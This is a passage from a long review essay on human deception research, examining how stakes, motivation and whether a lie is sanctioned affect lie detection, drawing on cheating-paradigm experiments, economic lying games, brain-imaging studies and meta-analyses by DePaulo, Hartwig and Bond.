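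A second measure supported only half of the pattern. Woodworth and colleagues compared senders' reports of how truthful they had been with their partners' judgments of the senders' truthfulness. In chat, the partners' judgments were less accurate when the sender was motivated. Face to face, motivation made no significant difference. This experiment therefore seems to offer stronger evidence that motivation helps liars in text-only chat than that it hurts them in person.

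Unlike a speaker, a person typing in a chat can take time to rewrite a clumsy sentence before the partner sees it, and motivated liars may have done well because they used that time. Woodworth and colleagues proposed checking this by transcribing spoken lies for chat partners to read, or by giving face-to-face liars as much time to prepare.

Some of the difference may come from what motivated liars write. Hancock, Curry and colleagues analysed 242 transcripts of typed conversations in *On Lying and Being Lied To* (2008) and found that motivated liars avoided causal terms. Woodworth and colleagues describe similar results and add that unmotivated liars relied more on simple denials and that partners asked motivated liars fewer questions. An explanation such as "because the train was late" gives a partner something to question, so leaving it out may make the lie harder to challenge.

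In *Factors that facilitate or impair kinesic and vocalic nonverbal behaviors* (2020), liars reported more motivation, unpleasant arousal, mental effort and control of their behaviour than truth-tellers did. They also moved and gestured less, and used more fillers such as "um". The same incentive may therefore put more pressure on liars than on truth-tellers. Leakage and motivational impairment both depend on this difference to explain how higher stakes could widen the gap between the two groups.

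### Frank and Ekman's thefts and opinions

Frank and Ekman (1997), in *The ability to detect deceit generalizes across different types of high-stake lies*, are most often associated with the claim that laboratory stakes have been too low. Hartwig and Bond quote their argument that stakes are central to the strong emotions that betray a liar. Woodworth and colleagues read them as saying that the liar must face possible punishment as well as be strongly motivated.

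In the first experiment, 48 observers judged whether men in two groups were lying. One group lied or told the truth about a mock theft, and the other about their opinions. Observers who judged the theft statements more accurately also tended to judge the opinion statements more accurately, and a second experiment replicated this. Since the two groups contained different men, observers could not have carried over what they had learned about one man's habits.

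The correlation suggests that the two kinds of lie share some cues, and that some observers notice these cues more than others. A person denying a theft and a person misstating an opinion tell different stories, so a shared cue is more likely to be in emotion or manner than in content. But the correlation could also arise because some observers paid more attention and so did better on both tasks.

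The correlation between observers' accuracy in Frank and Ekman's two high-stakes scenarios doesn't show that high-stakes lies are easier to detect, though it is sometimes taken to. Suppose that three observers score 45%, 50% and 55% on the theft scenario, and each gets the same score on the opinion scenario. Their scores would correlate perfectly, but their average would be 50%, no better than chance. To measure the effect of the stakes, a researcher would need to run the same scenarios with low stakes as well.

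High stakes can also help judges by revealing who has a reason to lie. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) created an incentive that predicted who would lie. Judges who knew about the incentive and also saw the senders' behaviour were almost perfectly accurate. A further experiment showed that the useful information was the incentive rather than the behaviour. Detectives often know who stands to gain from a lie, but an experiment that offers liars and truth-tellers the same reward removes that clue. So if detectives do better than laboratory judges, it need not be because suspects leak more emotion.

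### How high laboratory stakes can go

Manipulation checks suggest that senders in these experiments do care, although the differences between groups are moderate.

| Study | Source of pressure | What senders reported |
|---|---|---|
| Burgoon and Floyd | Talking to a friend instead of a stranger | Importance of deceiving: 9.1 against 8.0, on a scale from 0 to 10 |
| Woodworth and colleagues | Claim that skill at lying predicts success | Importance of deceiving: 5.2 against 4.2, on a scale from 1 to 7 |

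In Woodworth and colleagues' study, the high- and low-motivation groups' ratings differed by a d of about 0.6. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen sender from the low-motivation group would care more than one from the high-motivation group about a third of the time. Such overlap dilutes any effect of motivation, so the pooled d of 0.17 may be smaller than the effect that better-separated groups would show.

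A rating of 5 out of 7 means different things in different settings. Students can only judge by what they expect of a psychology experiment, and a suspect facing prison might choose the same number. Woodworth and colleagues acknowledge that their manipulation did not produce anything close to the fear of prosecution.

Research ethics prevents experimenters from fully matching the stakes of high-stakes field lies. Researchers normally have to obtain consent, let participants leave when they like and protect them from serious harm. They can't make a volunteer's job or liberty depend on a lie, and a milder threat loses much of its force when the volunteer is free to leave. Any real punishment would also fall on some honest participants, because judges often mistake truths for lies. Very large rewards may lead people who need the money to agree to something they would otherwise refuse.

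Researchers can pretend that the stakes are higher than they are, as Woodworth and colleagues did, but participants have to believe them. The more severe the threat, the less likely a university is to carry it out, and most participants in Li and colleagues' mock crime doubted that they would even have to write a statement. Participants may therefore stop believing the pretence long before it becomes unethical.

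Appeals to self-image avoid some of these problems, because a student can worry about being a poor nurse or a poor friend at no cost to the researcher. But they tend to create this worry by presenting lying as a useful skill, which probably reduces guilt, as Ekman expected with the student nurses. The experiments therefore raise the stakes but, by reducing guilt, make the lie less like a suspect's.

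The limit on laboratory stakes matters most for the finding that motivated liars are more convincing when people only read their words. In *Why Don't We Catch Liars?*, Ekman argues that strong emotion shows in the face and voice and may also disrupt the liar's thinking, which leads to evasive, implausible and stumbling accounts. Much of that would still show in a transcript. A student who wants to impress some peers may choose words more carefully, while a suspect who fears prison may lose track of the story. If Ekman is right, the advantage that motivation gives a liar in writing should shrink as the stakes rise, and could eventually reverse at levels of fear that researchers are not allowed to create.

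## Experiments in which people decide for themselves to lie

The experiments that raised the stakes all used sanctioned lies, so they could not show what changes when people lie without permission. To study unsanctioned lies, researchers usually give participants something to hide, question them about it, and see what they say.

### Something to hide

Exline, Thibaut, Hickey and Gumpert used what became known as the cheating paradigm in a 1970 study of eye contact and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). deTurck followed the same basic procedure and described it in detail in *Deception and Arousal* (1984).

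The researcher told 60 students that he was studying how groups of different sizes solve problems. Each student worked with a confederate, someone who posed as another student but worked for him. The two had three minutes to get acquainted, and the confederate was very friendly, so that the student would be less likely to report her later.

The pair then estimated the number of dots on each of five cards. The experimenter described the task as a very reliable intelligence test and said that the student's communication instructor would see the results. An interviewer asked the student how the pair had made its estimates. Nobody had cheated yet, so this first interview recorded how each student behaved with nothing to hide.

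Next, the experimenter went to fetch a second set of cards and left his folder behind. In the deception condition, the confederate complained that he had given them no feedback, opened the folder and pretended to find the answer key by accident. She read out the answers, said she would learn three of them, and asked the student to memorise the other two. She did this even if the student objected. The experimenter listened through a microphone and came back when she said, "I wonder where he is?" As the pair worked on the new cards, she pushed the student to give estimates close to the correct numbers.

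In the second interview, an interviewer who did not know whether the student had been involved in cheating remarked that the pair's new score was nearly impossible. The interviewer asked what strategy they had used, suggested that they must have done something else, and then asked what else had happened. deTurck counted any answer that left out the cheating as deceptive. He replaced the four students who confessed. The condition had 20 places, so about one in six of the students whom the confederate implicated confessed.

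The confederate and the microphone provide the ground truth, and the student decides whether to lie. But the design gives the student little choice about the cheating, so that deTurck can randomly assign students to have something to hide.

deTurck compared the liars with two groups of truth-tellers, whose confederates complained in the same way but left the folder alone. One group had an ordinary second interview. The other heard bursts of white noise before and during it, at a volume chosen to arouse them about as much as lying aroused the liars. deTurck measured arousal through electrodes on the hand. Between the two interviews, the average reading rose by 4.8 units in the liars and 3.7 in the noise group, and fell by 0.7 in the calm truth-tellers.

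Compared with the calm group, the liars began to touch themselves or objects more, gesture more, make more speech errors, pause more, take longer to answer and give shorter answers. The differences in touching, gesturing, pausing and time taken to answer also appeared in the comparison with the noise group. Arousal alone therefore doesn't seem to explain these four differences, which counts against the strongest version of context overshadowing. However, noise is a poor substitute for suspicion, because an honest student startled by a loudspeaker isn't worried about being disbelieved and hasn't just seen someone steal the answers to a test.

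### Levine's trivia game

Tim Levine's laboratory at Michigan State University gave participants more choice. The National Communication Association's *To Catch a Liar* (2009) describes how participants and a confederate played a ten-question trivia game for cash. The experimenter put a stack of banknotes in front of each player and removed a note for every wrong answer. The questions were hard (for example, "Who discovered X-rays?"), so most teams kept losing money.

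Partway through the game, the experimenter took a phone call and left to deal with an emergency, leaving the answers in a folder within reach. The confederate suggested cheating but dropped the idea if the participant refused. Afterward, an interviewer questioned the two players separately on camera and usually asked whether they had cheated. The researchers knew whether they had, because the confederate had been in the room.

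The participants decided both whether to cheat and whether to lie about it. The researchers had designed the game to meet three conditions that they thought most experiments did not meet: the researchers know the truth, the participants choose whether to lie, and it matters to the participants whether the interviewer believes them. The cash was only part of the stakes. Participants who cheated in federally funded research at their own university had reason to think they could be in serious trouble, and honest participants also wanted the interviewer to believe them.

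When other people watched the recordings, their accuracy depended heavily on what the interviewer had asked. If the interviewer followed the question about cheating with "Why should I believe you?", observers were right half the time or less. That question caught honest players off guard and made them look guilty. If the follow-up was "When I interview your partner, what are they going to say?", observers were right 70% of the time. Honest players knew what their partner would say, while cheaters had to guess whether the partner would confess.

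This difference of at least 20 percentage points is much larger than the two- or three-point effect that motivation had on judges in the pooled experiments. But both sets of answers came from unsanctioned lies, so the comparison shows the value of a good question, not whether permission matters. To test that, a researcher needs sanctioned and unsanctioned lies about the same event.

### Sanctioned and unsanctioned lies compared

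*Exploring sanctioned and unsanctioned lies in interpersonal deception* (Feeley, 1996) compared interviews in which people told the truth, told a sanctioned lie or told an unsanctioned one. The interviewees reported no differences across the three conditions in how nervous or involved they were, or in how hard they tried to manage the impression they made. The interviewers noticed no differences in behaviour either. Feeley concluded that the results supported the use of sanctioned lies in research.

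But neither the interviewees nor the interviewers reported a difference between lies and truths, so their ratings could easily have missed a smaller difference between sanctioned and unsanctioned lies. People who told unsanctioned lies did not report being more nervous than anyone else. This is evidence against the idea that such lies cause obvious distress, but we can infer little from it about subtler cues.

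In a later experiment, reported in *The behavioral correlates of sanctioned and unsanctioned deceptive communication*, Feeley and deTurck (1998) randomly assigned 93 students to three conditions and had trained observers code their behaviour. All the students tried to unscramble anagrams and then explained their strategies to an interviewer. In two conditions, a confederate first drew the student into looking at the answers. The experimenter asked students in one of these conditions to hide the cheating by lying to the interviewer about their high score, and gave those in the other no instructions about what to say.

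Compared with sanctioned liars, unsanctioned liars:

- made fewer speech errors
- hesitated less
- looked at the interviewer less
- referred less often to other people.

The observed differences were probably not tiny. If the groups were of equal size, an ordinary comparison of two groups of 31 reaches statistical significance only when d is at least about 0.5. But the significant results are likely to overstate the true differences, as in other small studies.

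These results don't fit the claim that sanctioned lies are just weaker versions of unsanctioned ones. Guilt might explain why the unsanctioned liars made less eye contact, but guilt and fear should also make speech less fluent, and these liars spoke more fluently. The experimenter's request may have turned the sanctioned lie into a performance. A student who has agreed to deceive the interviewer may try to invent a full story and stumble over it, while a student with no instructions can give a short answer such as "we just worked through them."

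The differences also don't show which kind of lie is easier to detect, because that depends on how much each kind of liar differs from truth-tellers. In deTurck's earlier experiment, unsanctioned liars made more speech errors than calm truth-tellers. If the same was true of the students who unscrambled anagrams, sanctioned liars differed more from truth-tellers in speech errors than unsanctioned liars did, and a judge who listened for those errors would have caught more sanctioned lies. A judge who watched the eyes might have done better with unsanctioned lies.

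Dunbar, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Veracity, Modality, and Sanctioning on Credibility Assessment*, used professional interviewers and a larger sample. A confederate encouraged 243 participants to cheat at a trivia game. The experimenter sanctioned some of the lies that followed but not others, and the interviews took place face to face or by video conference.

People confessed more often in the unsanctioned condition (79%) than in the sanctioned condition (58%). This fits Ekman's view that authorisation reduces guilt, although participants with permission may also have kept lying because they felt they had a job to do.

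The interviewers' overall accuracy ranged from 45% to 67%, and they judged honesty more accurately face to face than by video. They rated liars on video as more dominant, involved, relaxed and active than liars they met in person, especially when the lies were sanctioned. A researcher who studied only sanctioned lies told by video would therefore see unusually composed liars.

How many people confess varies widely between these studies, and the type of interview may be part of the reason.

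| Study | Interview | Share who confessed |
|---|---|---|
| deTurck | Interviewer hints that the score is impossible but never mentions cheating | About one in six |
| Levine's laboratory | Interviewer usually asks whether cheating occurred | About a third, depending on the questions |
| Dunbar and colleagues, sanctioned | Professional interviewer | 58% |
| Dunbar and colleagues, unsanctioned | Professional interviewer | 79% |

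Confessions change who is left in the sample. If everyone who did not confess kept lying, 42 of every 100 people in Dunbar and colleagues' sanctioned condition lied to the end, but only 21 of every 100 in the unsanctioned condition. Those 21 may well have been better liars than average. Any difference between the two sets of lies could therefore come from the permission or from who remained, and selection could also hide a difference that permission made. Self-selection occurred even among the people instructed to lie, since more than half of them confessed. Meta-analyses that pool comparisons of sanctioned and unsanctioned lies have the same problem.

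### Lying for money without an interviewer

Economists study voluntary lies with simpler tasks. In the sender-receiver game, which Gneezy introduced in 2005, one player sends another a true or false message about something only the sender knows. For example, option A might pay the sender €5 and the receiver €10, while option B pays the sender €10 and the receiver €5. The sender, who alone knows these payoffs, tells the receiver which option is better for the receiver, and the receiver then chooses.

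The researcher knows the payoffs and can label every message as true or false. But the rules allow either message, so a false one is a sanctioned lie even though the sender chose it freely. The label can also miss an attempt to deceive, because a sender who expects the receiver to do the opposite of what the message recommends might tell the truth to mislead.

In a private die-roll experiment, the researcher asks people to roll a die where no one else can see it and report the result, and pays them more for higher numbers. A false report breaks the instructions, so it is unsanctioned. The researcher can't tell whether any particular report is false, but can estimate how many are. If 60 people roll and 25 report a six, about 15 of those reports are probably lies, because chance would produce about ten sixes. Each of the 25 people therefore has about a 40% chance of having told the truth.

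These games measure how often people lie and how the rate changes with the reward. They provide almost no information about how people behave while lying, because participants lie only by reporting a number or choosing a message. Some televised games combine voluntary lies with conversation and far larger prizes, though their contestants are not a random sample of any population.

Greene and Paxton (2009), in *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions*, gave people the chance to lie while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Participants predicted computerised coin flips, winning money when they were right and losing it when they were wrong. On some trials they recorded the prediction in advance. On others they kept it to themselves and afterwards reported whether they had been right, which allowed them to lie. The researchers pretended to be testing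 whether people predict the future better when their predictions are private and worth money. If a participant pointed out that cheating was possible, the experimenter agreed and encouraged them to follow the directions.

A person who honestly reports their guesses about coin flips should be right about half the time. Greene and Paxton classified 14 of their 35 participants as dishonest because each claimed to have guessed correctly on at least 69% of the trials where they could cheat, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. These 14 claimed an average of 84%. Another 14, who averaged 52%, were classified as honest, and the remaining seven as ambiguous.

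This method identifies people who lied but not which of their claims were lies, as Greene and Paxton acknowledge. Someone who claims to have guessed right on 84% of the trials probably did so on about 50% and lied about the other 34%. About 60% of the claimed wins are therefore true, but the researchers can't tell which. To look for brain activity linked to lying, Greene and Paxton had to compare the dishonest group's mixture of true and false wins with wins from trials where cheating was impossible.

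The losses are easier to interpret because a participant who had a chance to cheat and reported a loss almost certainly told the truth. Dishonest participants took an average of 800 milliseconds to report such losses, compared with 611 when they could not cheat. Brain regions associated with cognitive control were also more active. Honest participants showed no sign of this extra effort and took 556 milliseconds, compared with 580 when they could not cheat.

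Greene and Paxton's dishonest participants were slower when they told the truth, which is a problem for detectors that treat slow answers as a sign of lying. *Memory-Based Deception Detection* (Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues, 2018) cites a meta-analysis of 114 studies that found a large average difference in response times between lies and truths (d = 1.05), but participants in such studies have typically lied on instruction. Greene and Paxton's participants had to decide each time whether to lie, and that decision may take more effort than the lie itself. An instruction to lie removes the decision, so a detector developed on instructed lies would have no examples of it to learn from.

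In *Cognitive control increases honesty in cheaters*, Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2020) designed a different scanner task so that they could identify individual lies. They showed 40 people pairs of pictures and told them that each pair contained three differences, but some pairs contained only one or two. Participants earned money by reporting that they had found all three, and they never had to point them out. This report was false for any pair with fewer than three differences.

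On average, people cheated on 26% of the pairs where they could. They cheated on 36% of the pairs with two differences and 16% of those with one. Speer and colleagues attributed this gap to smaller offences being easier to commit. Honest miscounting could also contribute, because someone who has found two differences and expects a third might imagine one.

Most participants sometimes cheated and sometimes refrained, so Speer and colleagues could compare the two decisions in the same person. Activity in brain regions involved in cognitive control was higher when frequent cheaters were honest and when people who rarely cheated did so. If mental effort produces cues, those cues may therefore show that someone is departing from a habit, whether the habit is honesty or cheating.

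| Design | What the researcher observes | What the researcher can label | Did the researcher permit the lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating paradigm | Speech and behaviour in an interview | Single lies | No, except in sanctioned conditions |
| Sender-receiver game | Choice of message | Single false messages | Yes |
| Private die roll | Reported numbers | The group's rate of lying | No |
| Coin flips in a scanner | Response times and brain activity | Each person's rate of lying | No |
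| Spot the difference in a scanner | Brain activity | Single false claims, including some possible mistakes | No |

### Who ends up lying

When people choose whether to lie, the liars and the truth-tellers may be different kinds of people. Suppose 100 people play Levine's trivia game, 45 cheat, and 15 of the cheaters confess. The researcher then compares 30 people who cheated and lied with 55 who did not cheat. If people who are willing to cheat tend to be more confident, the liars will look more confident even if lying has no effect on them. The bias can also hide a real cue, for example if only calm people attempt the lie.

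Geven and colleagues gave 433 students an online trivia quiz and offered course credit for a perfect score. Eight of the questions were easy. The other two, one of which asked who coined the word "dinosaur", were hard enough that fewer than one in ten people in a pilot study knew the answer to either, but anyone could find both answers online. The researchers told about a third of the students, chosen at random, to cheat. The rest could cheat if they wanted to, although the rules required them to work alone.

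The researchers classed students in the second group as cheaters if they got both hard questions right and as fair players if they got neither right. They excluded the 22 who got just one right. Of the remaining 237, they classed 175 as cheaters. These labels are inferences, since nobody watched the students, but they should rarely be wrong. At most 6% of the pilot sample had answered each hard question correctly, so few students would have known both answers.

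The cheaters were slightly younger than the fair players (d = 0.45). The gap of about half a year is unlikely to matter, but it shows that the groups differed before anyone had lied. They could also differ in traits that do matter in an interview. Geven and colleagues therefore gave everyone a personality questionnaire before the quiz, expecting cheaters to score lower on Honesty-Humility. Participants who were instructed to cheat were randomly assigned to do so, so they could serve as a baseline for whether the cheaters or the fair players were unusual.

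An extreme case shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Suppose a single normally distributed trait completely determines who cheats, and the 74% of people with the most of it do so. The cheaters will average about 0.4 standard deviations above the population mean, and the fair players about 1.2 below it. Comparing the two groups would mix the effect of lying with a trait difference of about 1.7 standard deviations. Comparing the voluntary cheaters with people randomly assigned to cheat would reduce that difference to about 0.4.

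After the quiz, Geven and colleagues gave the students a Concealed Information Test, which checks whether a person recognises details that only a guilty person should know. The students saw correct quiz answers among plausible wrong ones and had to deny recognising any of them. Both the instructed and the voluntary cheaters responded more slowly to the answers they were hiding. Geven, klein Selle and colleagues measured skin conductance, heart rate and breathing during the same kind of test in *Self-initiated versus instructed cheating in the physiological Concealed Information Test*. In that study, 65 of 174 people cheated on their own initiative, and their responses did not differ significantly from those of 68 people who cheated on request. A comparison of groups this size would often fail to detect a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation.

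These findings suggest that memory tests developed on instructed cheaters can also work on people who choose to cheat. They are weaker evidence about voluntary lying, because the researchers in the response-time study told every student to deny recognising the answers. Even the students who had chosen to cheat then lied on instruction.

Several other designs reduce self-selection while still letting people choose whether to lie. deTurck's confederate implicated students without giving them a choice, so only those who confessed were lost from the deception condition. deTurck also measured how each student changed from a first interview, which controls for stable habits such as fidgeting but not for differences in how strongly people react to pressure. Speer and colleagues went further by comparing false and honest claims from the same person, but this works only for people who make both. Greene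 and Paxton had to discard four participants who reported too few losses and may have been among the heaviest cheaters.

A researcher could avoid the problem by comparing everyone who was given the temptation to cheat with everyone who was not, regardless of what they said afterwards, because chance would decide who was in each group. But if 40% of the tempted group lied, and lying raised a cue by half a standard deviation, the groups would differ by only 0.2 standard deviations, and the study would need about six times as many participants as it would to detect the full effect. Dividing 0.2 by 0.4 would recover the effect of lying only if temptation had no other effect on behaviour. That seems unlikely, because a student who has seen the answer key and decides to confess may be just as nervous as one who decides to lie.

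## Meta-analyses of motivation, transgression and sanctioning

A single experiment on stakes or permission rarely includes enough people to detect a small effect. Meta-analysts pool many studies, so they can compare, for example, studies that offered senders a reward with studies that did not. Pooling makes the averages more precise, but a difference between the two sets may not come from the reward, because researchers who offer rewards may also ask harder questions or film longer interviews.

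### Cues that grow stronger with incentives

The 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo and her colleagues pooled 1,338 estimates of 158 cues, taken from 120 samples of senders. The typical cue was almost useless, but a few were much stronger in studies that gave senders an incentive to succeed. The last two columns of this table show how often a judge would be right using each cue alone, if half the statements were lies and the cue followed bell curves of equal width for lies and for truths.

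| Sign of lying the judge looks for | d without incentive | d with incentive | Correct without incentive | Correct with incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pitch | −0.02 | 0.59 | 50% | 62% |
| More tension | 0.15 | 0.35 | 53% | 57% |
| Less eye contact | 0.09 | −0.15 | 48% | 53% |

A negative d for eye contact means that liars made less eye contact than truth-tellers. Without an incentive, liars made slightly more. A judge who distrusts people who avert their eyes would therefore do slightly worse than chance on unmotivated senders and slightly better than chance on motivated ones.

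Because d measures the gap between lies and truths, context overshadowing predicts the same value with and without an incentive. The values for pitch clearly don't fit that prediction. They fit leakage better, and they agree with Ekman's finding that the student nurses' pitch rose when they lied. Motivational impairment also predicts a wider nonverbal gap, but higher pitch looks more like arousal than an overcontrolled performance.

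The reliability of each value in the table depends on how many studies contributed to it. The meta-analysis had an average of eight or nine estimates per cue, which leaves about four on each side once the studies are split by incentive. If each of those four studies compared 25 liars with 25 truth-tellers, two pooled values of d would have to differ by about 0.4 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The values for pitch differ by 0.61, those for eye contact by 0.24 and those for tension by 0.20. Popular cues such as eye contact have more estimates than average, so their values are more precise than this example suggests. However, the simulations in *Lessons From Pinocchio* suggest that selective publication inflates results from small studies, and the largest values are the most suspect.

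DePaulo and her colleagues also found that cues were more pronounced when success reflected on the sender's identity than when it brought money or another material reward. Telling students that good liars do well in their chosen career is an identity-relevant incentive, and a cash bonus is an instrumental one. This result fits DePaulo's self-presentation theory, and it means researchers can't rank studies by the size of the payment. A suspect who denies a theft has both kinds of motive, since he could lose his liberty and his good name.

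### Lies about transgressions

DePaulo and her colleagues also separated lies about transgressions, such as stealing or cheating, from lies about other matters, such as opinions. Liars seemed more tense than truth-tellers, with a d of 0.51 for lies about transgressions but only 0.09 for other lies. A judge who relied on tension alone would be right about 60% of the time in the first case and 52% in the second.

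For lies that did not concern a transgression, the meta-analysis reports a d of −0.01 in its text but −0.07 in its table for how long liars took to start answering. Either value is too small to help a judge.

The difference in tension is some of the better evidence that lies about serious matters are easier to detect, but lying may not be its cause. In most studies of transgressions, including Li and colleagues' mock crime, only the liars have done something wrong, and they might be just as tense while confessing. Researchers would need to record guilty people telling the truth to separate the effect of the lie from that of the deed.

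Lies about transgressions include sanctioned denials of mock crimes, so comparing them with other lies can't show whether permission to lie matters. The comparison does suggest that researchers can produce stronger cues to deception in the laboratory by having participants lie about a mock theft rather than an opinion.

### Motivated senders look less honest

Stronger cues should help judges who notice them. In the experiments that Bond and DePaulo pooled in 2006, raising senders' motivation improved judges' accuracy by perhaps two or three percentage points. They also compared whole studies with low and high sender motivation, and judges were no better at telling lies from truths in the high-motivation studies. According to Hartwig and Bond, those studies included statements by suspects in serious crimes.

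Judges were, however, more likely to think that highly motivated senders were lying, whether or not they were. The effect was clearest when judges could see or hear the senders, which suggests that pressure affects how people look and sound more than what they say.

An earlier set of four meta-analyses by Hartwig and Bond, *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), helps explain this. The first examined how 66 behaviours and impressions related to judges' decisions in 153 samples. Judges strongly associated lying with an impression of incompetence (r = 0.59). An honest person who is frightened of a detective may hesitate, mix up dates and correct himself, and so seem incompetent. Judges will then doubt him for much the same reasons they doubt a frightened liar.

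The two comparisons of motivation may be compatible. In the experiments, random assignment kept everything but motivation the same, so their small gain in accuracy is better evidence of cause and effect. The stakes in those experiments were low, while the comparison between studies includes much higher stakes. But those studies also differed in their people, lies and interviews, and any of these differences could have offset a gain from motivation.

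Judges may overlook good cues, so neither result shows how detectable the lies were. Hartwig and Bond therefore tested how well a statistical formula, rather than human judges, could separate lies from truths.

### From a multiple correlation to 68% accuracy

Hartwig and Bond's 2014 meta-analysis drew on 125 documents, 33 of them unpublished. Each document had to report how well two or more cues, chosen in advance by the researchers, jointly predicted lying. Hartwig and Bond excluded physiological measures and machine-learning methods. They also excluded stepwise regression, which keeps whichever cues happen to work best in a sample and so exaggerates how well they predict lying.

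Hartwig and Bond expressed each result as a multiple correlation, R. For 13 samples, the original researchers had reported only the percentages of lies and truths they classified correctly, so Hartwig and Bond estimated R from those percentages. If a formula flags 75% of lies and 30% of truths as deceptive, for example, the points on a standard bell curve with 75% and 30% of cases below them are 0.67 and −0.52, so the lies and truths are about 1.20 standard deviations apart (d). The equation R = d/√(4 + d²) then gives an R of 0.51. For 15 samples, the reported results were incomplete, often stating only that they were "not significant", and Hartwig and Bond filled in a typical non-significant value.

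The pooled R of 0.52 includes some chance fitting, which can be large in small samples. If a researcher fits ten worthless cues to 61 statements, the average R² will be 10/60, which corresponds to an R of about 0.4. Hartwig and Bond's correction for this, and the conversion to a percentage, take three steps, with N for the number of statements and p for the number of cues:

1. Estimate how much of the variation between lies and truths the cues would explain in the whole population: T = 1 − (1 − R²)(N − 1)/(N − p − 1). With R = 0.523, N = 147 and p = 10.57, R² is 0.27 and T is 0.22.
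2. Allow for the fact that the weights in the formula come from a limited sample and are slightly wrong. The squared correlation on new statements is [(N − p − 3)T² + T]/[(N − 2p − 2)T + p], or 0.17. Its square root is 0.42.
3. Convert 0.42 into a d of 0.93 and then, with the cutoff midway between the two means, into Φ(0.93/2), or 68% correct.

The result depends heavily on N. Hartwig and Bond used the mean, and one unusual study makes the mean much larger than the typical sample. That study analysed 8,406 utterances by only 32 speakers and used 255 features of speech. It contributes about 40% of all the statements listed in the appendix. Hartwig and Bond report that leaving it out hardly changes the raw R, which goes from 0.523 to 0.528, but they do not report what happens to the corrected value. Their formulas give these results:

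| Sample size used in the correction | Number of cues | Corrected R | d | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 (mean of all samples) | 10.6 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 68% |
| 90 (mean without the unusual study) | 8.9 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 66% |
| 61 (median) | 8.9 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 62% |

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because researchers with few statements may also have used fewer cues. Still, the accuracy of a formula from a typical study in this literature might be closer to 65% than 68%. That would beat the 54% that human judges achieve, but by less than the headline figure does.

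In the 114 samples where Hartwig and Bond could find the figure, the strongest single cue had an average correlation of 0.43 with lying. This corresponds to a d of about 0.95, compared with a median of 0.10 for individual cues. Much of the difference comes from choosing the strongest cue after seeing the results. Even if ten cues were unrelated to lying and to each other, the strongest would typically show a correlation of about 0.24 in a sample of 61 statements. The strongest cue may also differ between samples, so an investigator could not know in advance which one to watch.

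### Detectability at different levels of motivation

Hartwig and Bond found almost no relationship between motivation and detectability. R was 0.55 for highly motivated senders, 0.48 for moderately motivated ones and 0.54 for those with no special motivation, differences that could easily have arisen by chance. Lies accompanied by strong emotion were about as detectable as other lies (0.55 against 0.51), and students' lies were about as detectable as non-students' (0.50 against 0.55). It made little difference whether people lied in an interview, a monologue or a conversation.

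The moderately motivated group came out lowest, but it should have fallen between the other two if higher stakes steadily exposed liars. The comparison between moderate and no motivation is the fairer one, because most samples in both groups are experiments, and it does not support the leakage hypothesis.

Hartwig and Bond describe detectability as stable across settings, which is true of the categories they compared but not of the individual samples. They estimate that real differences between samples, rather than chance, account for 62% of the variation. If those differences follow a bell curve, the underlying R would range from about 0.21 to 0.74 across the middle 95% of settings, or from about 57% to 77% correct after a proportional correction for chance fitting. None of the six variables that Hartwig and Bond tested, alone or together, explains why lies are much easier to detect in some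 studies than in others.

They argue that this variation is modest by the standards of social psychology. The standard deviation of true effects was 0.32 times the mean, while the median ratio for 355 other areas of research was 0.79. However, R can never be negative, and chance fitting pushes it up in every sample. Both raise the mean and make the ratio smaller than it would be for an effect that can go in either direction.

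### What the 16 highly motivated samples can show

A statistically non-significant result can mean that there is no difference or that the study could not detect one. With only 16 highly motivated samples and the variation between samples that Hartwig and Bond report, the 95% interval around their R of 0.55 runs from roughly 0.45 to 0.65. After the proportional correction, a formula would be right between 65% and 73% of the time on highly motivated lies, compared with about 69% on lies told without special motivation. The data are therefore compatible with high stakes making lies about four percentage points easier or harder to detect.

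That is enough to reject the strongest claims for leakage. If high-stakes lies were so obvious that a formula could catch 85% of them, these samples would almost certainly have shown it. But the same evidence does not rule out an effect as large as the two or three points that motivation added to judges' accuracy in experiments.

It is also consistent with the large change in pitch that DePaulo and her colleagues found. Suppose a formula starts with a d of 0.93, and high stakes then add pitch as an independent cue with a d of 0.59. The combined d is √(0.93² + 0.59²) = 1.10, which raises accuracy only from 68% to 71%. A cue can therefore go from useless to fairly strong while changing accuracy too little to detect reliably with 16 samples.

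The samples are also an odd test of a theory about faces and voices. The appendix lists 1,496 statements by highly motivated senders, and two-thirds of them come from four samples in which nobody was lying face to face. One of the four consists of 202 company financial statements, some fraudulent. These have no facial or vocal cues, and several people may have spent weeks revising them. Hartwig and Bond's averaging method gives large samples less weight than their size would warrant, but written and recorded language still contributes substantially to the pooled value. A much smaller sample, six statements by one convicted murderer, has an R of 0.93. Fitting just two cues unrelated to deception to six statements would give an R of about 0.6 by chance.

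The whole meta-analysis has the same emphasis on language. On average, 48% of the cues in a study concerned the content of speech and another 14% were written, while 20% were visible and 11% vocal. The rest were general impressions, such as nervousness. If motivation makes a liar's delivery worse but the wording better, a formula based mostly on wording might not capture the worse delivery, or the two changes might cancel out. Hartwig and Bond found that the mix of cues in a study had no significant effect on detectability, but they did not report whether motivation affected verbal and nonverbal cues differently, which is what motivational impairment is about.

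Errors in ground truth, which are more likely in criminal cases than in experiments, could also hide an effect of high stakes. If 10% of the lies and 10% of the truths in a balanced sample are mislabeled for reasons unrelated to how people behaved, the correlation between the cues and the labels will be only 80% of its true value. An observed R of 0.55 would then correspond to a real one of about 0.69. But if investigators label a statement false partly because it sounded vague, the errors would inflate the correlation, because vagueness would predict the label even if it has nothing to do with lying.

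### Why the result can't separate stakes from permission

All the highly motivated lies were unsanctioned, while most of the others were probably sanctioned, so the high- and low-motivation lies differed in both stakes and sanctioning. Hartwig and Bond did not code sanctioning as a separate variable.

Statistical adjustment can't solve this problem. In Hartwig and Bond's regression, motivation still made no significant difference when the other five variables were held constant. But a regression can separate motivation from another variable only if the two vary independently. Every highly motivated sample was also coded as having strong emotion, and the regression did not include permission. The studies contain no high-stakes sanctioned lies, so no statistical method can use them to estimate how high stakes affect sanctioned lies.

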